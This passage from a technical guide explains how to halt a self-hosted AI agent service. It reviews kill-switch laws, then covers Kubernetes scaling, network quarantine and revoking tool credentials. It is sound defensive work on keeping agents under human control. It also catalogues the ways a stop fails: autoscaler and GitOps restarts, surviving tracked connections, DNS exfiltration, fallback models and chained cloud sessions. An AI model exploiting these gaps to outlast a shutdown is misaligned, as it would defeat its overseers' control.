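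Neither duty applies yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. An assistant that looks up orders would probably not count as high-risk, but a system that screens job applicants would, even if the example company used the same model for both.

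Even then, the Act would leave most of this design to the company. Perez notes that it does not specify who may order a halt, on what evidence, or when operation may resume. Other laws can apply sooner. Under the EU's data protection regulation, a company whose agent leaks customers' personal data generally has 72 hours from learning of the leak to notify the authority.

Perez examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found a binding stop requirement in only seven. Three of these provide a way to stop a running system: the EU Act, a Korean law on information services and Vietnam's AI law. The Korean law could apply directly to a self-hosting company. It lets government agencies require users as well as developers to activate an emergency shutdown when people's lives or physical safety are in imminent danger. Vietnam's law requires developers and providers to fix, suspend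 or recall a system after a serious incident and to notify the authorities.

The American proposals mostly target companies that develop AI models, not those that host them. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would apply to developers above a threshold of computing power and revenue, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown. It would not cover a company that only runs a downloaded model. ITPro also lists AI Emergency Button bills in both chambers, and presents the push for a kill switch as a demand on companies that develop the most capable models, known as frontier models. The Stop Rogue AI Act would have NIST write standards and best practices for controlling agents, which a self-hosting company might find useful. The Senate blocked an attempt to fast-track its Emergency Button bill in September, and in mid-November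 Feldgoise and colleagues still described the kill-switch requirements as proposals. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier (2026) objects that lawmakers have not made clear who would trigger such a switch, what it would shut off or when its use would be justified.

California's order of 18 September 2026 does not create a duty for self-hosting companies either. Governor Gavin Newsom set up an expert panel to draft a guide to AI safety, and The Indian Express reports that the panel will study a kill switch for advanced systems as one option. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, require only frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, and neither law gives anyone the power to halt a model.

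## How is the service stopped so that it does not restart?

Kubernetes, the orchestrator in the example deployment, runs each copy of a program in a Pod, a wrapper around one or more containers. On every machine in the cluster, a program called the kubelet starts the containers and normally restarts any that exit, so killing the agent worker's process does not keep the worker stopped. If a container keeps failing, the kubelet waits longer before each restart, from 10 seconds up to five minutes by default, according to Kubernetes' *Pod Lifecycle*. A worker that has crashed several times can therefore look stopped when it is about to start again.

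Deleting the whole Pod doesn't keep the service stopped either, because a control loop called a controller arranges a replacement, as LearnKube's *How does the Kubernetes controller manager work?* explains. Kubernetes' *Controllers* compares such a loop to a thermostat because it acts on any difference between what is running and the declared state, such as the number of copies set in an object called a Deployment.

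Deleting the Pod can briefly leave the company with two agents sending mail. Kubernetes stops counting a Pod as an active copy once it begins to shut down, so the replacement may start while the old worker is still finishing.

### Changing the declared state

The engineer has to set the Deployment's replica count to zero. The controller then removes the Pods and creates no more, but other software can raise the count again.

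An autoscaler changes the worker count according to load. According to Kubernetes' *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling*, the built-in autoscaler leaves a Deployment alone after somebody sets its count to zero by hand, if the autoscaler's own minimum is above zero. With version 1.37, Kubernetes (2026) enabled by default a feature that lets the autoscaler itself reduce the count to zero when a queue is empty and start workers again when tasks arrive. When the autoscaler sets the count to zero, it records a condition called `ScaledToZero`, and without that condition it leaves the count at zero. If it has already removed an idle worker when the emergency begins, the engineer's command to set the count to zero changes nothing, and the next task could start a new worker. Deleting the autoscaler as well prevents it from doing so.

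KEDA, an add-on that starts and stops workers in response to events such as queued messages, poses a similar risk. KEDA's *Scaling Deployments, StatefulSets & Custom Resources* describes two settings for pausing it. `paused: "true"` holds the number of workers at its current level, so a running worker keeps running. `paused-replicas: "0"` reduces the number to zero and holds it there. An operator under pressure could easily pick the wrong setting, so the company should write down the correct command beforehand.

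Deployment automation can undo all of this. Argo CD, a common deployment tool, copies the configuration in a Git repository to the cluster. If its self-heal option is on, it reverses manual changes after five seconds by default, according to Argo CD's *Automated Sync Policy*. If the option is off, a replica count manually set to zero normally stays at zero until somebody commits a new configuration, which Argo CD picks up within about three minutes. The engineer therefore sets `automated.enabled` to `false` to switch off automated sync before changing anything else. Argo CD treats an empty field (`null`) as on. If a template called an ApplicationSet manages the application, changing the single application has no effect, and the company needs a different procedure, tested in advance.

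Other tools and people can also restart the service. A colleague who reapplies an old configuration file restores any replica count written in it. GitLab's management software for Kubernetes used to override the replica count when administrators scaled a component to zero for a backup, until the change described in *Don't override Deployment replica counts of zero*. Once the service is down, it's worth also committing the replica count of zero to Git, so that any tool reading the repository gets the same count.

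The engineer must stop scheduled jobs separately. Suppose the example company has a nightly job that starts a temporary copy of the worker to chase late orders. Suspending the schedule prevents future runs but does not stop a run that has already started, according to Kubernetes' *CronJob*. The engineer must also suspend that run, which deletes its Pods after the usual grace period, according to the Kubernetes design document *KEP-2232*. When the company resumes the schedule, Kubernetes immediately starts missed runs if the job has no starting deadline, so somebody should set one first.

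A standby copy in another region usually runs on a separate cluster with its own declared state, so setting the replica count to zero in the first cluster doesn't stop it. The stop may even activate the standby, because failover software that redirects requests when the main site stops responding will treat an emergency stop like a power cut. The engineer has to run the stop on both clusters, starting with the standby if failover is automatic.

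### A single server

A smaller operator might run everything in Docker containers on one server, without Kubernetes. Each container has a restart policy. With the policy `always`, a container that an engineer stops by hand starts again when Docker itself restarts, for example after a reboot. With `unless-stopped`, it stays stopped, according to Docker's *Start containers automatically*. The engineer can remove the policy with `docker update --restart no` and then run `docker stop`, which by default gives the process 10 seconds to exit before killing it.

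On most Linux machines, systemd starts and supervises services. If a service's configuration contains `Restart=always`, systemd restarts the process if somebody kills it, but not if somebody stops the service with `systemctl stop`. A stopped service can still start again at the next boot, or when a timer or another service triggers it. `systemctl disable` removes the start at boot, and `systemctl mask` blocks every start, including a manual one. Masking can fail when the service's file is in `/etc/systemd/system`, where administrators usually put their own service files, because the mask has to go in the same place under the same name. The engineer then has to move the file before masking the service. When a service is stopped, systemd usually gives it 90 seconds to exit before killing it, though distributions and individual services change this limit.

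### Graceful and forced termination

Kubernetes normally gives a program a grace period to finish, 30 seconds by default. During this period, the kubelet first runs any preStop hook, a cleanup command that the developers have attached, and then has the container software send the main process a TERM signal. The program can use this signal to save its work or can ignore it. When the grace period ends, a KILL signal, which no program can ignore, ends any processes still running.

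At its usual pace, the example worker would make ten more tool calls in those 30 seconds. The grace period may also be much longer than the default. KEDA's documentation discusses a worker that needs three hours to process one message, and suggests delaying termination so that it can finish. That is sensible in normal operation, but in an emergency the example worker, given a three-hour grace period, could make 3,600 more calls while Kubernetes listed it as "Terminating". If the kubelet restarts during the wait, the full grace period begins again.

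The engineer can override the grace period when deleting the Pod. In conference slides, Katz (2024) calls `--grace-period=1` the fastest way to shut a Pod down gracefully. One second gives the example worker time for at most one call. Katz also links to a code change about a bug where the grace period set in a second delete command had no effect. Scaling to zero already triggers a first deletion, so the company should test that the shorter period works after scaling down on its version of Kubernetes.

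A force deletion, with a grace period of zero and the `--force` flag, can make the engineer think a Pod has stopped when its containers are still running. Kubernetes removes its record of the Pod at once, without waiting for the machine to confirm that the program has ended. On a healthy machine, the kubelet kills the containers shortly afterwards. On a machine that has lost contact with the cluster, the containers may keep running even though the Pod no longer appears in the list.

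*Debugging Forever Terminating Pods in Kubernetes* (gangmuk, 2025) describes a Pod running a Llama model that stayed in "Terminating" because its machine was unreachable. Kubernetes had already started a replacement elsewhere, and the stuck Pod's description still showed healthy containers. In an emergency, an engineer should power off the unreachable machine through the cloud provider's console or a remote management port. Stopping the kubelet is not enough, because containers keep running without it.

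Killing the worker abruptly does little more harm to the company's work than leaving an order half-written, but it erases the contents of memory unless somebody copies them first. Once the worker has stopped, the inference servers can take their normal 30 seconds to shut down, unless someone may have tampered with them.

### The worker and the model need separate stops

If the company stops only the three inference servers, the agent worker keeps running with its four credentials. It reports errors and keeps retrying while its tasks wait in the queue. When the servers restart, the worker may resume the task that caused the trouble.

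A gateway can have a fallback, a rule that forwards requests to another model when the first does not respond. If the example's gateway had a fallback to an outside provider, stopping the replicas would move the agent to the provider's model within seconds, and customers' data would start leaving the company. The stop has to remove the fallback too, and the provider's usage records will show whether any requests went through it.

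Sub-agents are harder to find. One that runs inside the worker's Pod ends with it, but another may run as a separate job or on a different machine. MI9, the supervision system that Wang and colleagues propose, records each time an agent creates a sub-agent and tracks which permissions pass between them. Responders could use that record as a list of what to stop. The record may have gaps, because some agent frameworks expose mostly tool calls rather than every step. Wang and colleagues evaluated MI9 on synthetic scenarios, so their results don't show how complete its records would be in a live service. A simpler precaution is to let the worker start sub-agents only as Kubernetes jobs with a fixed label, so that one command can find them all.

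Stopping only the worker leaves the model answering anyone the gateway lets in. This is useful for staff with text questions. But another team's script or an agent on someone's laptop may be calling the same address, and if someone has tampered with the weights, these callers will still get answers from the altered model. Operators can identify these callers from the gateway's log.

In either case, responders should block new tasks and hold the queued ones without deleting them, because they help explain what the agent was doing.

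### Actions already sent

A payment or email that another system has already accepted can still go through after the worker has stopped, and Gulf News warns that a dashboard showing no activity can hide this. Responders therefore need a list of every action, its current state and whether they can reverse it.

They should start from the logs of the receiving systems and compare these with the worker's own log. A call without a recorded reply is uncertain, because the worker may have died after sending the request, and the other system may have carried it out anyway. Suppose that the worker made 200 calls in the ten minutes before the stop at 14:32 on 8 December. The list might look like this:

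| Action | State | Can the company reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| 30 customer look-ups | Completed | There is nothing to reverse, but responders check whose data the agent read |
| 45 order changes | Completed | Yes, from the order system's history, unless the goods have left |
| 5 order changes not yet processed | Pending | Yes, if the order team cancels them in time |
| 105 mails delivered | Completed | No; the company can only send a correction |
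| 14 mails in the mail service's queue | Pending | Yes, if the mail service deletes them before they go out |
| 1 mail without a reply | Unknown | The mail service has to look it up by its message number |

The pending entries come first because they can be cancelled only for a limited time. The work goes much faster if every tool call has a unique number in both the worker's log and the receiving system's log.

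The same number helps prevent duplicate mail at restart. Many queues hand out a task again if no worker has confirmed finishing it, so a new worker could resend mail that may already have gone out. Kubernetes' documentation on scheduled jobs advises developers to make jobs idempotent, meaning that a second run has no further effect, because a job may occasionally run twice. A mail tool can come close to this by refusing any message number it has already handled. Without such a check, somebody has to go through the held tasks by hand before the worker restarts.

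### The stop in the example deployment

Suppose that the example company uses Argo CD with self-heal, KEDA to start the worker, the nightly job and a standby cluster. The restricted program on the stop machine can then contain these commands, in this order:

| Command in outline | What happens without it |
|---|---|
| Set `automated.enabled` to `false` in Argo CD | Argo CD restores the configuration in Git after five seconds |
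| Set `paused-replicas: "0"` in KEDA for the worker | The next queued task starts a new worker |
| `kubectl delete pod -l app=agent-worker --grace-period=1` | The old worker has up to 30 seconds left, enough for ten calls |
| Suspend the nightly schedule, then any run in progress | A temporary copy of the worker continues, or starts that night |
| `kubectl scale deployment gateway inference-server --replicas=0` | The model answers other callers, or a fallback does |

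The program sends the same commands to the standby cluster. For a narrower stop like the one on 8 December, which left text answers available, it would skip the last command.

Kubernetes can accept a command long before the programs end, so the engineer then checks the result:

1. List the Pods in every part of both clusters, including those without the expected label. No worker, inference server or unfinished job should remain.
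2. Log in to each machine and list its containers. Platform9's *Forcefully Delete Kubernetes Pod* recommends this for stuck Pods, using `docker ps` or, for the containerd software, `ctr`.
3. Run `nvidia-smi` on each machine with NVIDIA graphics processors (GPUs). It shows which processes are using them and how much memory is occupied. A loaded model usually takes up gigabytes, so nearly empty memory is good evidence that no inference server is left there. The command should run on the machine itself, because inside a container it may not show other containers' processes.
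4. Send a test request to the model's address and confirm that nothing answers.
5. Search the logs of the order system, the customer database, the file storage and the mail service for new activity under the worker's four credentials.

Even when the GPU is empty, a small model could be running on an ordinary processor, or a script could be running without a model. The logs of the receiving systems would show either one if it used the company's tools. The worker normally makes about 20 calls a minute, so a minute without calls is some evidence that it has stopped, but a container waiting to restart can go five minutes without making a call. The engineer should therefore repeat the checks after ten minutes, and again after the nightly job's scheduled time.

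A new log entry can appear even if the stop worked, because the order system may still be finishing an instruction it accepted at 14:31. In that case, the entry will have the same request number as that instruction. If the number is new and the request came from one of the company's own machines, a process is still running there. If a request with a new number came from an outside address, somebody may be using a stolen credential.

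## How is network access removed?

The engineer blocks network traffic in both directions so that a process the stop missed can do little harm to other systems. Blocking ingress keeps new requests from reaching the service, and blocking egress keeps the agent from acting on the systems behind its four tools, because the worker opens all those connections itself.

Removing the service's public address blocks only incoming connections. Machines without a public address usually reach the internet through a NAT gateway, which sends out traffic from many machines under one shared address. The worker fetches its tasks from a queue, so it could keep sending mail while tasks remained there, even if nobody could reach the service.

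Closing only egress or only ingress leaves a gap, because most firewalls automatically allow replies to permitted requests. Google Cloud does not let customers block these replies. With only egress closed, an attacker who could still send requests to the example's gateway could receive customer data in the replies. An attacker's program inside the cluster could also call out and receive new instructions in the reply if only ingress were closed.

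### Where to cut

| Place | Speed | Reach | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNS record | Minutes to a day | New callers who use the service's name | Callers keep old answers or know the numeric address |
| Load balancer | Seconds for new connections, often minutes for open ones | Ingress through that load balancer | Open connections drain slowly |
| Gateway | Seconds | Requests to the model | Tool calls take another route |
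| Kubernetes network policy | Usually seconds, without confirmation | Chosen Pods, both directions | Another policy still allows the traffic |
| Cloud firewall rule | Usually seconds | Whole machines, both directions | Open connections continue |
| Virtual network or switch port | Seconds | Every program behind it | The machine has a second connection |
| Physical cable | Minutes, if somebody is in the building | Everything on that cable | The logs and the management path go too |

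Deleting the DNS record, which translates the service's name into a numeric address, is the weakest of these cuts because other computers keep a copy of the address for a period called the time to live. Switching off the company's name server can keep the old address in use for longer. IETF's *Serving Stale Data to Improve DNS Resiliency*, an internet standard, lets a lookup server continue using an expired address that it fails to refresh. A reply that the name does not exist replaces the old address, so the company should keep the name server running and delete the record there.

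A load balancer spreads incoming connections over several copies of a program. When an engineer removes a copy from its list, the load balancer normally stops sending it new connections but lets the open ones finish, which is called draining. On AWS, Amazon's cloud platform, the older Classic Load Balancer drains for 300 seconds by default and an hour at most, then forcibly closes any connections still open. The Network Load Balancer closes them after the delay only if the customer turns that option on, according to AWS's *Edit target group attributes for your Network Load Balancer*. AWS recommends a delay of at least 120 seconds so that requests can finish. That suits maintenance, but in an emergency it gives an attacker with an open connection two more minutes.

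Draining has no effect on the worker's tool calls, which do not pass through the load balancer.

A network policy, a Kubernetes rule about which connections a Pod may make or accept, can block both incoming and outgoing connections. AWS's *Incident response and forensics* warns that it may not stop an attacker who has taken over the machine the Pod runs on. The engineer then needs a firewall rule for the whole machine, which affects every container on it. The order system and the customer database can also block the cluster's addresses at their own firewalls, which an attacker on the cluster doesn't control.

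### Open connections

Many firewalls use connection tracking. The firewall checks its rules when a connection opens, records the connection in a table, and passes later packets on that connection without checking the rules again. This saves work, but a program can keep using a connection it opened before the engineer added the block.

On Google Cloud and Microsoft's Azure, a new rule affects only new connections. Google Cloud keeps tracking a connection as long as at least one packet passes every ten minutes. AWS keeps passing packets on a tracked connection until the connection has been idle for a set time, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 security group connection tracking*. The default limit is 350 seconds on most of its newest generation of machines and five days on the others. The example worker makes a call every three seconds, so a connection it held open to the mail service would never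 reach any of these limits.

If the rules allow all traffic in both directions, AWS usually does not track the connection, and removing the rule ends it at once. But AWS always tracks connections through a NAT gateway, and these can stay open after the rule is removed. An engineer who sees an untracked test connection drop immediately might wrongly conclude that the worker's connection to the mail service, which goes through the gateway, has ended too.

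Other products differ in whether a rule change affects connections that are already open. Huawei Cloud's *Does a New Security Group Rule or Network ACL Rule Take Effect* describes a system that rechecks some existing connections after a change to the inbound rules, but applies changes to the outbound rules only to new connections. The agent's tool calls are outbound, so a new rule would not block calls made over existing connections. On Juniper's firewalls, a rule change does not affect sessions in progress by default, according to the training video *Policy rematch*. OpenStack, software for running a private cloud, behaved the same way until its developers treated this as a bug and fixed it in 2016, according to Launchpad's *Existing connections are not dropped with ovs-firewall when rule is removed*. An operator therefore has to test the product and version it runs.

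Whether a new Kubernetes network policy ends existing connections depends on the network plug-in, the software that enforces the policies, according to Kubernetes' *Network Policies*. AWS tells responders that a deny-all policy may help by severing all connections to a Pod, but Kubernetes does not guarantee this. Tigera's *Connection tracking* explains that Calico, a common plug-in, normally checks only the first packet of an allowed connection, so an existing connection can continue after a policy change. Tigera, the company behind Calico, says a connection usually expires after about a minute without traffic, but Linux kernel documentation gives a default of five days for an established connection, so the one-minute expiry can't be relied on.

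The engineer can end an open connection in several ways:

- **End the process on one side.** Stopping the worker closes its connections. If nobody can find the process, the database team can close every session that uses the worker's login.
- **Delete the tracking entry.** On Linux, `conntrack -D -s` followed by an address deletes the entries for all connections from that address, according to the manual published by Arch Linux. The next packet then has to pass the new rules. Some plug-ins keep their own table, which needs a different command.
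- **Use a block that ignores tracking.** On AWS, a network ACL checks every packet entering or leaving a subnet (a section of the network), so it breaks existing connections. It also affects every other machine in that subnet.

The engineer should block traffic in both directions before deleting any connection-tracking entries. In *iptables not dropping existing connections when rule disabled*, a user of Proxmox, which runs virtual machines, reports that a remote login stayed connected after the rule allowing it was removed. Trying to empty the tracking table did not help. The login resumed even after the virtual machine's network had been disconnected for five minutes.

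By default, Linux can start tracking a connection that is already under way. If the firewall still allowed outbound traffic, an outgoing packet may have put the session back in the tracking table. This is only a guess about a single report, but the five-minute test shows that an unplugged cable should stay out until the processes on the machine have ended.

### Routes through other systems

A worker that cannot reach the internet can still send data there through a system that can. Several common kinds of system make this possible:

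- A proxy forwards requests to outside addresses for other machines.
- A package mirror downloads software from the internet when a machine asks for it. The request can carry data out, and the download can bring instructions in.
- A message queue holds messages until another program collects them, and that program may have internet access.
- Shared storage can pass files to a website, a business partner or a backup service.

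When OpenAI denied its research workloads outbound access on 20 July 2026, it also cut them off from its package server.

Data can also leave through name (DNS) lookups, which a firewall may not block. A program can put stolen data in a name it looks up, and servers pass the query along until it reaches one the attacker runs. On Google Cloud, firewall rules can't stop a machine from reaching the server that answers its lookups. AWS's ordinary firewall rules don't affect lookups through AWS's own resolver, but a separate DNS firewall can filter them. Microsoft exempts its lookup service by default but lets customers block it with a special rule.

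Data can leak even through an approved destination. The example's mail service handles mail for many companies, and a rule that allows traffic to its network addresses allows traffic to every customer's account. An attacker with an account there could send the company's data to that account.

To find these routes, the company can list every system the service can reach, then every system those can reach, and continue until nothing new appears. It should also note who or what reads the data the service leaves behind. Suppose the company's website publishes one folder of the file storage every hour. A file the worker wrote before the cut could appear on the website afterwards, so the engineer has to pause the publishing job too.

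### What must stay open

After the network is cut, logs still have to leave the machines and the engineer still has to give commands. Both go over the separate management network that the stop machine uses.

Log entries should travel in one direction, from the machines to a log collector that opens no connections back. An ordinary firewall cannot make this path strictly one-way because it lets replies through. A data diode can, because it physically carries signals in only one direction. A company without one can use a collector that accepts new entries, returns only acknowledgements and cannot reach the internet. The last condition matters because a program can write stolen data into its own log, and a collector that forwards entries to an outside service would send that data out of the network.

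A program on each machine should send the logs, so that the worker's Pod needs no exception to the network block. Kubernetes always allows traffic between a Pod and the machine it runs on, which helps the engineer inspect a quarantined Pod. But if the log program or a proxy on that machine accepts requests from Pods, the quarantined Pod can still use it.

Isolating a whole machine without leaving a management path cuts it off from Kubernetes. Its Pods may then keep running while Kubernetes starts replacements on other machines, unless the replica count is zero.

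### Preparing the block in advance

The company can write a blocking rule during the emergency, or it can deny all traffic by default from the beginning and allow only the connections the service needs. AWS's *Network security* recommends starting with a policy that denies everything. In an emergency, the engineer then only has to remove the rules that allow those connections. A default-deny policy also limits what the agent can reach before anyone notices a problem.

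A deny rule written under pressure can look correct and still leave egress open, so the agent can keep sending mail. On Google Cloud, a rule with no stated direction applies only to ingress. A Kubernetes policy with no rules and no stated direction also blocks only ingress.

Existing permissions can also stop a new rule from blocking traffic. Kubernetes policies can only add permissions, so a new deny-all policy does not override an older one that lets the worker reach the mail service. According to AWS's *Security group rules*, AWS combines the rules of all the security groups (its sets of firewall rules) attached to a machine, so an isolation group must replace the others. Google Cloud applies the matching rule with the lowest priority number, so an emergency rule needs a lower number than any rule that allows the traffic.

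Removing a permission can also fail without an error message. In an AWS account's default network, this happens when the details in a command to remove a firewall rule do not match the existing rule. AWS advises customers to check afterwards that the rule has gone.

Another reason to set up the network policy in advance is that a new policy can take time to take effect. Kubernetes may start a Pod before the network plug-in has processed the policy, leaving the Pod unprotected for a while. Once the plug-in has processed the policy, it must isolate any new Pod before any of the Pod's containers start.

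CNCF's *Safely managing Cilium network policies in Kubernetes* (2025) warns that a company's first default-deny policy may block traffic that nobody thought to list. Cilium, another network plug-in, has two ways to preview a policy's effect before enforcing it, and some previews work best with records of past traffic. The company should record at least a month of traffic so that the list includes jobs that run only at the end of the month.

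Engineers will still have to write some rules during the emergency, such as one that blocks a newly discovered address while everything else keeps working. Standard Kubernetes network policies have no deny rules that could override an existing permission, so engineers have to add the block to the firewall outside the cluster or use a plug-in that has its own deny rules.

### The quarantine in the example deployment

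The example company gives the service its own namespace, a section of the cluster that can have its own policies. One permanent policy denies all incoming and outgoing connections. Separate policies, each labelled `emergency=remove`, allow the connections the service needs. The machines' firewall controls the log and management paths.

| Connection | Normal operation | Quarantine |
|---|---|---|
| Staff and worker to the gateway | Open | Closed |
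| Gateway to the replicas | Open | Closed |
| Worker to its queue and four tools | Open | Closed |
| Pods to the name lookup service | Open | Closed |
| Machines to the log collector | Open | Open |
| Stop machine to the machines | Open | Open |
| Anything else | Closed | Closed |

The quarantine consists of these steps, on both the main cluster and the standby:

1. Confirm that Argo CD's automated sync is off, so that it does not restore the deleted policies.
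2. Run `kubectl delete networkpolicy -l emergency=remove` in the service's namespace.
3. If an attacker may control a machine, replace its firewall rules with a prepared set that allows only the log collector, the stop machine and the connection to Kubernetes.
4. On each machine, delete the tracked connections to and from the service's Pods.

Deleting the wrong policy would open the network instead of closing it. The permanent policy must therefore never carry the label, and the restricted program on the stop machine should accept only this one delete command. For a narrower stop like the one on 8 December, the program would remove only the worker's permissions.

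Kubernetes doesn't report when the plug-in has applied a change, so the engineer has to test the quarantine. To test it from the inside, the engineer starts a small test Pod on each machine, with the worker's network labels but none of its credentials. Each machine needs its own Pod because the plug-in may apply the change sooner on some machines than on others. Each Pod attempts a name lookup and connections to the mail service, the order system, another Pod, the package mirror and an outside numeric address, and every attempt should fail.

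For the outside test, a colleague tries to reach the gateway from an office laptop and from a phone on a mobile network, using both the service's name and its IP address. A Pod elsewhere in the cluster tries to connect directly to the inference servers. These attempts should fail too. The engineer then checks that a new log entry reaches the collector and that the stop machine can still list the containers on each machine.

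A failed connection is evidence of a block only if the connection would otherwise have worked. A second test Pod, outside the quarantine and allowed to reach the same addresses, should therefore be able to connect. If it also fails, the mail service may be down.

All these tests open new connections, so they would pass even if an old connection had survived. The engineer therefore lists each machine's tracked connections with `conntrack -L`. None should involve a quarantined Pod, except connections between the Pod and the machine it runs on.

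Firewall logs can reveal activity that the tests miss, but an empty log is only weak evidence that there was none. Google Cloud records connections only for rules with logging switched on, and only on a best-effort basis, according to its *Firewall Rules Logging*. Repeated refused connections from a quarantined machine are more informative, because they mean a program there is still running and attempting outbound connections.

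## How are the credentials for tools revoked?

Stopping the worker and closing the network leaves the worker's four tool credentials valid, and anyone who has copied them can use them from another machine. The company's firewall may keep strangers away from the order system and the customer database, but the file storage and the mail service are on the internet, where a thief can reach them. The Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man therefore lists revoking or replacing an agent's credentials among the immediate steps when an agent has misused its tools. The centre also prefers containment that an operator can reverse. A company usually can't restore a cancelled key, but that is a weak reason to wait, because it can issue a new one.

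Every credential has an issuer, which creates it, and a receiver, which accepts it. The mail service both issues and receives the permanent API key. The company's login server issues the signed token, and the order system receives it. How quickly revocation takes effect depends largely on whether the receiver checks with the issuer before accepting a credential.

### Permanent API keys

A permanent API key is a long random string that the mail service looks up in its list of valid keys. Once an engineer deletes the key from that list, requests that use it fail, usually within seconds. Otherwise, the key can work for years.

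Most of the delay comes from finding somebody who can log in to the mail service's website. The usual replacement procedure adds to it, because engineers create a new key and move every program to it before deleting the old one. In an emergency they should delete the old key first and accept that mail stops. They should also check the account for keys that nobody recognises, since a key with administrative rights can often create others.

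### OAuth tokens

OAuth is a common standard for giving a program limited access to another system. The program presents an access token with each request. When that token expires, the program uses a longer-lived refresh token to get another access token. A thief who has the refresh token can keep getting new access tokens, so revoking only the current access token achieves little.

*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) defines a standard request for revoking refresh tokens and access tokens. It requires issuers to support revoking refresh tokens but only recommends this for access tokens. If an issuer supports both, revoking a refresh token should also revoke the access tokens from the same grant. Otherwise, those access tokens work until they expire. Even a successful revocation may take a while to reach all of the issuer's servers.

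The revocation request suits a program that cleans up its own tokens, for example when a user logs out. Lodderstedt and colleagues write that it is not generally meant as a defence against theft. The request must contain the token itself, which the engineer may not have, and the issuer accepts it only from the program the token was issued to. The stop machine would therefore need the worker's login, which could also be used to get new tokens. It is better to give the stop machine access to the issuer's administrative function for ending all of the worker's grants at once.

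The issuer returns a success code (200) both when it revokes a token and when the token was already invalid, so revoking a mistyped token appears to succeed. If the issuer returns 503, the token probably still works and the script should try again.

*OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015) describes how a receiver can check with the issuer whether a token is still active. To reduce traffic, the receiver may store the answer temporarily, but a token revoked in the meantime keeps working there until the receiver checks again. If a system stored answers for five minutes, a thief could keep using a stolen token for up to five minutes after it was revoked. Richer notes that highly sensitive systems can switch off this storage, though this increases traffic.

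The engineer can use the same query to check a revocation, but the issuer also returns "not active" when it has no record of the token or when the system asking isn't authorized to make the query. The engineer should therefore query the token both before and after revoking it. A change from active to inactive is good evidence that the revocation worked, while a single "not active" afterwards could result from a mistyped token.

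### Signed tokens

The worker's token for the order system is an access token that contains everything the order system needs to validate it. The login server signs the token with a private key. The order system checks the signature with the matching public key, reads the expiry time and lets the worker in without contacting the login server. This check is fast and works even when the login server is down, but the order system cannot detect that somebody has revoked the token.

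Microsoft describes the same problem in Azure DevOps, its service for software developers. Without an extra channel between the token issuer and the service, the service can take up to an hour to detect that an administrator has deleted a user's account, because the user's existing token must expire first.

The example company runs the order system itself, so it can make that system reject revoked tokens. The order system could keep a list of refused token numbers, or check on each request whether the worker's account is suspended. Suspending the account is safer because it also covers tokens whose numbers nobody knows. The company has to build either check before an emergency happens.

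### Temporary cloud sessions

On AWS, a program gets temporary credentials for a session by assuming a role, which is a named set of permissions. According to AWS, the session lasts an hour by default and up to 12 hours if the customer changes the setting. AWS's *Permissions for temporary security credentials* states that nobody can revoke these credentials once AWS has issued them. The session stays valid, but AWS checks its permissions at every request, so the customer can take the permissions away. AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* explains how to do this.

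The "Revoke active sessions" button adds a rule to the role that denies all requests from sessions issued before a certain time. AWS sets that time about 30 seconds into the future, to catch sessions that begin while the rule spreads through its systems. Anyone who can still assume the role after that gets a new session that the rule does not affect. The rule also locks out every other program that uses the role, and it has no effect on permanent AWS keys.

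For an emergency stop, denying all access is often better than the rule on issue time. AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* describes a ready-made policy, `AWSDenyAll`, that an administrator can attach to a role. It blocks both old and new sessions until someone removes it, though it may take a few minutes to take effect. The rule on issue time is more useful when the company wants legitimate programs to log in again immediately.

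The choice also affects which permissions the emergency account on the stop machine needs. Adding the time-based rule requires the `PutRolePolicy` permission, which also lets the account write a policy that gives the role more access. AWS lets customers restrict an account to attaching one named policy, so attaching `AWSDenyAll` can be the emergency account's only permission.

Explicitly denying the role access is more reliable than removing its ordinary permissions, because the file storage may have its own policy that grants the role access. An explicit denial overrides that policy.

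### Leased logins, SSH keys and certificates

Software such as HashiCorp's Vault leases the worker its database login, creating a new login for each lease. It arranges the leases in paths, like files in folders, so one command can revoke every login under the agent's path, including those that the nightly job or a forgotten copy of the worker obtained.

The lending software has to reach the database to delete a login, so the login remains if the quarantine cuts that connection. Vault's `-force` option removes Vault's record of the lease even when the deletion fails, so an engineer who used it in this case could wrongly conclude that the login was gone.

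Blocking a login may not close database sessions that are already open. In the PostgreSQL database, for example, a session continues after an administrator changes the password or forbids new logins. The database team should block new logins first and then end the open sessions, because otherwise a program can reconnect at once.

SSH, the usual way to log in to a server remotely, has the same weakness. Deleting the agent's public key from a server's list of accepted keys prevents new logins but leaves open sessions running, and somebody has to delete the key on every server that lists it. SSH certificates expire by themselves, and a company can block one earlier by adding it to a revocation list and copying the list to each server. But if a server can't read the list, OpenSSH, the most common version of SSH, refuses all logins with keys, which could lock the engineers out.

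Programs also use certificates to identify themselves when they open encrypted connections. A receiver normally detects a revoked certificate only if the company has configured it to check, and only when a new connection opens.

### The kill switch at Okta

Okta, which sells identity and login software, uses the term "kill switch" for a manual procedure in its product for AI agents. An administrator has to disable the agent's record, the application linked to it, and the authorization server that issues the tokens. The agent then can't get new tokens, but those it already has remain valid until they expire unless an administrator revokes them too.

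If an operator disables all three objects but does nothing else, a 60-minute token could therefore keep working for up to an hour. Disabling the authorization server may also cut off other applications that depend on it, which is a good reason to give the agent its own. Okta's software does not yet trigger the switch automatically, though the company plans to add this. Until then, Okta tells customers who need a fast response to set up monitoring alerts and keep a written procedure.

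### What can defeat a revocation

An engineer may hesitate to revoke a credential that other programs share, such as a mail key that the billing program also uses.

An attacker may also have used a stolen credential to create others. Netskope's *Securing AWS Temporary Tokens* warns that an attacker can keep access through temporary tokens after the victim revokes the compromised credentials. On AWS, a session under one role can also start a session under a second role, and denying the first role does not end the second session. If the company attaches a label called a source identity when the first session begins, the label carries over to the sessions started from it. Engineers can then deny every session with that label, provided the denial covers all the roles involved.

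API Evangelist (2026) describes a graph that runs from a login session through refresh and access tokens to delegated credentials and running jobs. An instruction to "revoke this agent" is ambiguous unless the company has decided how much of that graph it covers. For the example company, the instruction should cover at least the sub-agents and the nightly job.

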